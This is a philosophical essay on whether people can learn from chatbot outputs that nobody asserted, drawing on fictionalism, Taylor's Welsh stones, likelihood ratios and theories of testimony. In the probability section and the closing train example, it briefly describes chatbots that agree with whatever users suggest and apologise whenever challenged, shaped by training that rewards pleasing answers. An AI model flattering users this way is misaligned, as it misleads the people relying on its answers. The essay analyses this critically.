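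Make-believe can also have practical uses. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks her listener to imagine a boot to help him find a real town. Similarly, Mallory thinks that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri says nothing, but that it conveys something useful about the film. He doesn't claim that every user is playing along. People who argue with a Twitter bot because they think it is human are mistaken.

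Mallory's main argument is that people either believe they are dealing with an agent, which would be mass delusion, or make believe that they are. But people could also do neither. A passenger who reads "The next train leaves at 16:10" from the forgotten printer needn't believe in a speaker or imagine one. Many people may use a chatbot the same way when they want a quick fact, even if they play along when they want company.

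He also combines the claim that users pretend the output is meaningful with the claim that they pretend somebody is telling them something, but we can separate the two. If words get their meaning from their history or from convention, a user doesn't have to pretend that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is meaningful English. She might only pretend that somebody is telling her so. This more modest fictionalism keeps Mallory's explanation of the secretary without treating every true answer as meaningless.

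Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism makes chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory applies his account to pocket calculators as well, and thinks chatbots differ from them mainly in being better props for a conversation. Williams and Bayne think chatbots really are closer to human speakers, and don't just appear to be. Mallory could grant that far more happens inside a chatbot than inside a calculator and still ask why that should make it more of a speaker. Williams and Bayne's answer is their theory of proto-assertion, so the objection is only as strong as that theory. The objection still leaves Mallory needing to explain when treating a chatbot as a speaker would stop being pretence, because he limits fictionalism to existing chatbots and allows that later systems might have intentions.

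Mallory compares learning from a chatbot to learning from a scientific model, which some philosophers also regard as a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne's other objection is that if all scientific models and theories are fictional in the same sense, it is no longer clear how a literal asserter differs from a fictional one. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but a fictionalist can drop the comparison and still use the secretary example.

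### Can people think a machine has lied?

Fictionalism is partly a claim about what users are doing, so experiments could count for or against it. Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) reports an early one. According to Green and Michel, it provides strong evidence that people are willing to attribute lies to machines, and its participants were also willing to judge that such a machine had acted immorally. On the usual view, only something that can assert can lie, so if the participants meant their answers literally, they were treating the machine as an asserter.

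The fictionalist can reply that Kneer's participants read about a robot in a story. Someone who has read *Othello* will agree that Iago lied and that it was wrong of him, without believing that Iago exists. The result therefore fits Mallory's view about as well as it fits the view that people take machines to be real speakers. It also can't show that machines lie, since people could be wrong about that.

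A better test would use a real chatbot and people with something at stake. Researchers could find users who had paid for a ticket because of a chatbot's false answer, and ask them whether the chatbot lied, whether they meant that literally, and who owed them an apology. If they said it had literally lied and wanted the chatbot to apologize, make-believe would be a poor description of what they were doing. If they called the chatbot a liar but wanted the company to apologize, they would be treating the chatbot more like a character and the company as having vouched for its words. Moffatt, who had a refund at stake, brought his claim against the airline.

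## Can one learn from words that nobody said?

Only some words that nobody said can inform a reader. If Air Canada's chatbot had output the airline's real policy, Jake Moffatt would have learned that he couldn't claim the reduced fare after his trip, whether or not anybody had asserted it. People also learn the time from clocks, which assert nothing. But nobody could learn the capital of Spain from stones that rolled down a hillside and happened to spell it out.

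### A welcome to Wales

The best-known case comes from the American philosopher Richard Taylor's *Metaphysics* (1974, first published in 1963). A railway passenger sees white stones on a hillside that spell "THE BRITISH RAILWAYS WELCOMES YOU TO WALES". She will feel certain that somebody arranged them. Taylor grants that she can't prove this from the pattern alone, since the stones might have rolled into place one by one over the centuries. But if the stones are her only reason for believing that she is entering Wales, he argues, she can't rationally also believe that they got there accidentally. By "accidentally" he means through natural forces that serve nobody's purpose, so even a perfectly predictable landslide would count.

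In his other example, someone digs up a stone with scratches on it, and a scholar translates them as a record that a man called Kimon died there fighting the army of Xerxes. If the stone is someone's only reason to believe that Kimon died there, they can't also hold that a volcano made the scratches.

Taylor makes an exception for marks with a natural origin, which can still be evidence about themselves, how they arose, and whatever is causally connected with them. For example, scratches that a glacier left on a rock can show which way the ice moved. The exception is broad, because a thermometer's reading is also causally connected with the temperature.

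### What the stones are worth as evidence

Probability theory gives a more exact version of Taylor's point. How far a piece of evidence should move a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If *p* is the claim and *E* the evidence, then

odds on *p* after *E* = odds on *p* before *E* × P(*E* | *p*) / P(*E* | not *p*)

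Stones that fall by chance are as likely to spell the welcome in England as in Wales. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is 1, so the passenger should be as confident as before that she is in Wales.

Suppose a source outputs a sentence in 90% of the cases where it is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false. The ratio is 90/20, or 4.5. Someone who first thought the sentence was 50% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 1, should end with odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Someone who began at 10% should end at about 33%, and so should still think the sentence is probably false. The figures here and in the table are hypothetical.

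| Source | Outputs the sentence when it is true | Outputs it when it is false | Ratio | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones that fall by chance | Almost never | Equally seldom | 1 | 50% |
| A fairly reliable source | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user suggests | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| A habitual liar | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

The agreeable chatbot is no more informative than the stones. If a user writes "It's Barcelona, isn't it?" and would have got a "yes" either way, she learns nothing about Spain from the reply, however fluent it is. A liar is quite informative to anyone who knows his habits, because when he intends his hearer to believe one thing, she learns that the opposite is probably true. The calculation requires only that the output depend on the facts in a way the reader has some idea of, whatever anyone intended.

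The formula also shows that Taylor slightly overstates his case. He says it would be irrational to treat the stones as evidence while supposing that they *might* have fallen by chance, but only someone who is sure that they did should ignore them. Suppose the passenger has seen the stones and thinks it equally likely that they fell by chance and that the fairly reliable source put them there. Her confidence should stay at 50% if they fell by chance and rise to 82% if the source put them there, so overall it should be about 66%.

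Users of chatbots can also err in the other direction, by counting the same evidence twice. If two independent sources each had a ratio of 4.5, their agreement would have a ratio of about 20 and would raise a belief from 50% to 95%. But when a user asks one chatbot the same question twice, the same parameters produce both answers, so a mistake in the first is likely to recur in the second. If it is certain to recur, the second answer adds no evidence. Asking two chatbots from different companies is better, but their training texts may contain the same errors.

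### Does reliability need a purpose?

Taylor was chiefly interested in our senses. We trust our eyes to inform us about things other than our eyes, and he thought we couldn't consistently do so while believing that purposeless natural forces produced them. Moin stresses in *Reconsidering Taylor’s Design Argument* that this is only a conditional claim about what it is rational to believe together, not a proof that God exists. If Taylor was right, though, a source could be a trustworthy guide only if some purpose lay behind it, so learning from words would require intention after all.

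Pieranna Garavaso and Lory Lemke objected in 1990 that natural selection isn't an accident in the relevant sense. Animals with reliable senses were better at defending themselves and finding food, so those senses spread. Moin replies that selection favours what helps an animal survive, which may not be the truth. People who hear leaves rustle behind them tend to suspect an animal or another person when it is only the wind, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator.

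That is a good reason to expect some systematic errors, but an oversensitive sense of danger still provides evidence. If someone suspects an animal 95% of the time when there is one and 40% of the time when there is only wind, her suspicion has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A process that doesn't aim at truth can therefore produce something whose outputs depend on the facts.

Taylor considered whether the Welsh sign could have formed by accident and survived because it was useful, and called this possible but immensely implausible. It is implausible as a story about stones, but suppose that stones had fallen into this shape in many places on both sides of the border, and that railway staff had left the Welsh signs alone and cleared away nine in ten of the English ones. A passenger who saw one of the remaining signs would then have evidence of being in Wales, with a likelihood ratio of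 10, although nobody had arranged the stones. Taylor could answer that the staff have a purpose, but boggy ground on the English side could have swallowed the same share of the signs without one.

Training a chatbot is more like clearing stones than arranging them, because it keeps whatever scores well. Rewarding true answers will make the outputs depend on the facts, but rewarding pleasing ones can favour falsehoods, as natural selection can favour false alarms. The engineers' good intentions don't change the ratio.

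Moin reports that another critic, Walter O'Briant, distinguished in 1967 between symbols, which work only through conventions, and an "index", which indicates something without any convention. O'Briant thought we can infer a purpose from a symbol but not from an index. The stones in Wales are symbols if somebody arranged them, and smoke is an index of fire. A chatbot's answer has the form of a symbol, but a user can rely on it as she relies on smoke, as long as it is connected with the facts.

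### What being told adds

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from merely believing her statement. If a friend tells you that Madrid is the capital of Spain, you could treat her remark as evidence, as you would treat smoke as evidence of fire, and work out how likely she is to be right. Moran thinks this would leave out what is distinctive about being told something. On his view, your friend openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she tells you, and this makes her utterance a reason for you to believe it. He uses this idea to explain a puzzling part of Grice's definition, the requirement that recognising the speaker's intention should give the audience a *reason*. Recognising your friend's intention gives you a reason because it involves recognising that she takes responsibility for what she says.

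The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an argument that such an assurance isn't evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can assure you of something without meaning to. Nickel draws the same contrast using a man called Frost, who claims that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. On the assurance view, someone who believes Frost takes his word for it rather than weighing his claim against her other evidence.

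Taking someone's word also affects who is to blame for a mistake. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) defends Austin's view that a speaker can be more than causally responsible for a hearer's mistake. If you believed me only because you had judged me reliable, I could fairly ask why I should answer for that judgment. But if you took my word for something I told you, I accepted responsibility for your belief when I addressed you.

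Eavesdroppers are a well-known problem for the assurance view. In Jennifer Lackey's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging sincerity. Your friend assured only you, but it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. The view also seems to require too much of small children, who learn from their parents before they can think about what other people intend them to recognise.

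I think the example of Evelyn is convincing about justification but not about responsibility. If the shop turns out to be closed, Evelyn can't complain that anyone told her it was open, as you could if a friend had told you. An assurance may give the hearer a right to complain without giving her better grounds for her belief. A chatbot's user may be in Evelyn's position, with good evidence that Madrid is the capital of Spain but no assurance from anyone.

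A listener may also need evidence to find out whether she has been given an assurance. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, keeps the idea that telling isn't giving evidence but adds that listeners use evidence to interpret what a speaker is doing. The customer of a bank's chatbot needs such evidence to work out whether the bank is vouching for an answer about overdraft fees.

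### Reliable statements

Lackey thinks that what matters is whether statements are reliable. Her example is Stella, a teacher whose creationism prevents her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the textbooks, though, and teaches her class that it did. Her pupils seem to come to know this from her, although she doesn't know it herself. If so, a chatbot's lack of beliefs is no obstacle to learning from it. (Stella does intend to convey the point to her class, so the case doesn't show that a source can lack intentions too.)

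Lackey also distinguishes two kinds of testimony, one defined by the speaker and one by the hearer. A speaker testifies in the first way if she reasonably intends to convey some information through the content of what she communicates. She testifies in the second way if her hearer reasonably takes her act of communication to convey the information, whatever she intended. A chatbot's answer about Madrid meets part of the second definition, since the user reasonably takes it to convey that Madrid is the capital. But the definition also requires an "act of communication", and someone who thinks that only a being with intentions can perform one will deny that the chatbot testifies in either way. Lackey's reason for thinking that reliable words can teach us something would still apply.

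An answer can also combine facts that nobody had put together before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2002 report by the United Nations Population Commission. As it describes the case, different members had studied North, Central and South America, and nobody believed the combined claim about all three until the report came out. The Commission still seems to have testified to that claim, so genuine testimony may not require that anyone already believe it. There may also be nobody who already believed what a chatbot says when it summarizes several studies, but usually no person or organization presents that summary as its own, as the Commission did with its report.

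If reliability is what counts, a user needs to know whether she must check for it first. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. Their opponents hold that people may believe what others tell them unless there is reason for doubt. Lackey imagines that you find a notebook dropped by aliens, which appears to describe, in English, how hungry tigers ate some of them. You have no reason to doubt it, but it would be irrational simply to believe it, because you have no idea how alien notebooks come to contain what they do.

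A chatbot is less mysterious than the notebook, but the example suggests that its users also need positive reasons to trust it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that we have a right to trust other people partly because we naturally sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. Psychologists dispute how well that sense works even with people. It developed to notice cues such as hesitant voices and shifty looks, but a chatbot may output a false date in exactly the same style as a true one.

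Positive reasons to believe a chatbot are easy to get on some topics. A user can look up ten capitals and find that the chatbot was right about all of them. But she learns little from this about its reliability on the dates of obscure battles, just as a friend who knows a lot about music may know nothing about politics. Reliability on the particular question matters even when the answer is true, as Sanford Goldberg's example of Fred shows. Fred is normally reliable, but he makes up a story that Barney was at a conference all day, and by luck Barney was. Wilma believes Fred, with good reason, but she doesn't seem to know where Barney was. Similarly, if a chatbot's answer about the battle is in effect a lucky guess, the user has a true belief but hasn't learned the date, however well the chatbot does on easier questions.

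Reading an instrument differs from both taking someone's word and relying on her statements. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants, who tell us things, from indicators, which we learn from by observing them. A person can also be an indicator, as when a doctor can tell from a patient's flushed face that he has a fever, even if he denies it. Almotahari suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, which Craig would call indicators. Almotahari adds that some animal signals don't fit the distinction comfortably and may be a better model for chatbots. A bird's alarm call, for instance, is more than a symptom, because such calls evolved partly through their effects on other birds, but the bird needn't be giving anyone its word.

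The comparison with clocks is right about assurance, but it makes chatbots sound easier to use than they are. A clock only tells the time, and anyone can check how accurate it is. People ask chatbots millions of different questions, and the reliability of the answers varies with the subject and even with the wording. The user also has to understand a sentence before she can check anything.

### Pretending that an output means something

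Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, but they agree that people gain knowledge from them. Their explanation is that readers attribute meaning to words that have none of their own, which they call "ersatz meaning". If an ant leaves a trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader, Sita, will automatically take it to be about the animal or sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect she pretends that a competent speaker of English produced it, though she will readily admit that the trail itself means nothing.

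The same pretence is more useful with a chatbot. In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about which sense of "bat" applies. But the user will assume the word means the animal, since otherwise the output would be irrelevant to her question and obviously false. Taking it to mean sports equipment wouldn't strictly be a misunderstanding, because there is nothing to misunderstand, but it would be unlikely to give her the knowledge she wants. They propose that, other things being equal, readers should choose the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to their knowledge.

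Pretence alone can't explain the knowledge, because Sita can pretend just as wholeheartedly with the ant's trail and learn nothing about her window. The chatbot's outputs must also be true more often than chance when people read them as English. The rule about benefits needs this condition too, because a reader who always chose the interpretation that best fitted her existing beliefs could never find out that she was wrong. If she is sure that the red glasses belong to Maya, she'll take an ambiguous "she" to be Maya and become more confident for no good reason. She needs an interpretation on which the chatbot's past outputs have generally turned out to be true.

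A reader can sometimes use an output as evidence without taking it to express any proposition. Suppose a certain lichen grows only on damp rock, and a patch of it happens to have the shape of the word "DAMP". A climber who knows about the lichen can conclude that the rock is damp. She could conclude the same if the patch had the shape of "DRY", because she is relying only on the presence of the lichen.

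A chatbot's user can't ignore the words like this. She has never seen most of the sentences it outputs, so she can't have learned separately what each one indicates. She relies instead on the general pattern that when the chatbot outputs a sentence meaning that something is so, it usually is so. To apply the pattern to "Madrid is the capital of Spain", she has to know what the sentence means in English, but she doesn't have to believe that this output expresses a proposition. It is enough that the sentence would express one if a speaker used it in the ordinary way.

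So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can consistently say that a user learns the capital of Spain from a meaningless output. Their opponents will say that the pattern is much easier to understand if the chatbot's words have kept the meanings they had in the texts people wrote. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the whole history of how training produced the pattern while denying that this history gives the output a meaning. The fact that people learn from chatbots therefore doesn't settle which side is right.

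Hattiangadi and Schoubye also ask, without answering, whether someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot is asserting things is still justified in relying on it. That seems to depend on why she relies on it. A passenger who mistakes a recorded announcement for a live one still learns which platform to go to, because the recording is as reliable as an employee would be. But a user who trusts a medical answer only because she thinks somebody checked it and stands behind it is basing her belief on something false. If she discovered her mistake, she would need a different reason to go on believing the answer.

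### After the missed train

Three people want to know when the last train leaves. A colleague tells the first that it leaves at 23:40, the second reads 23:40 on the station's timetable, and the third gets 23:40 from a language model running on his own laptop. If the three sources are equally reliable about trains, and all three people know this, then they have equally good evidence. But the train leaves at 23:10, and all three miss it.

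The first can blame his colleague, who told him the wrong time. She owes him an explanation, and an apology if she was careless. The second has no individual to blame, but he can complain to the railway, which published the timetable. The third can blame himself for not checking, or criticise the developers for making a poor model, but nobody told him that the train left at 23:40.

They can all ask for reasons. The colleague may remember that she was looking at the Sunday timetable, which explains her mistake and suggests that her other times are fine. The model may also output a reason, even a good one, but it needn't be what led to the answer. The third man should therefore judge it as he would an argument on an unsigned sheet of paper, by checking whether its premises are true and support the conclusion.

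The colleague's and the model's retractions differ even more. If the colleague says "Sorry, it's 23:10," she can't tell the next person 23:40 without contradicting herself, and anyone who has heard her can hold her to the correction. The model's apology doesn't carry over to its next conversation. It is some evidence that the earlier time was wrong, but only weak evidence if the model apologises whenever a user objects.

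Being answerable can also make a source more reliable. The colleague knows she'll have to face the man on Monday, so she has a reason to check the timetable before she speaks. If he knows that she takes such things seriously, he can reasonably give her remark a higher likelihood ratio than a stranger's. The third man can't rely on his model having such a reason to be careful, so he should check the timetable himself before he sets out for the station.
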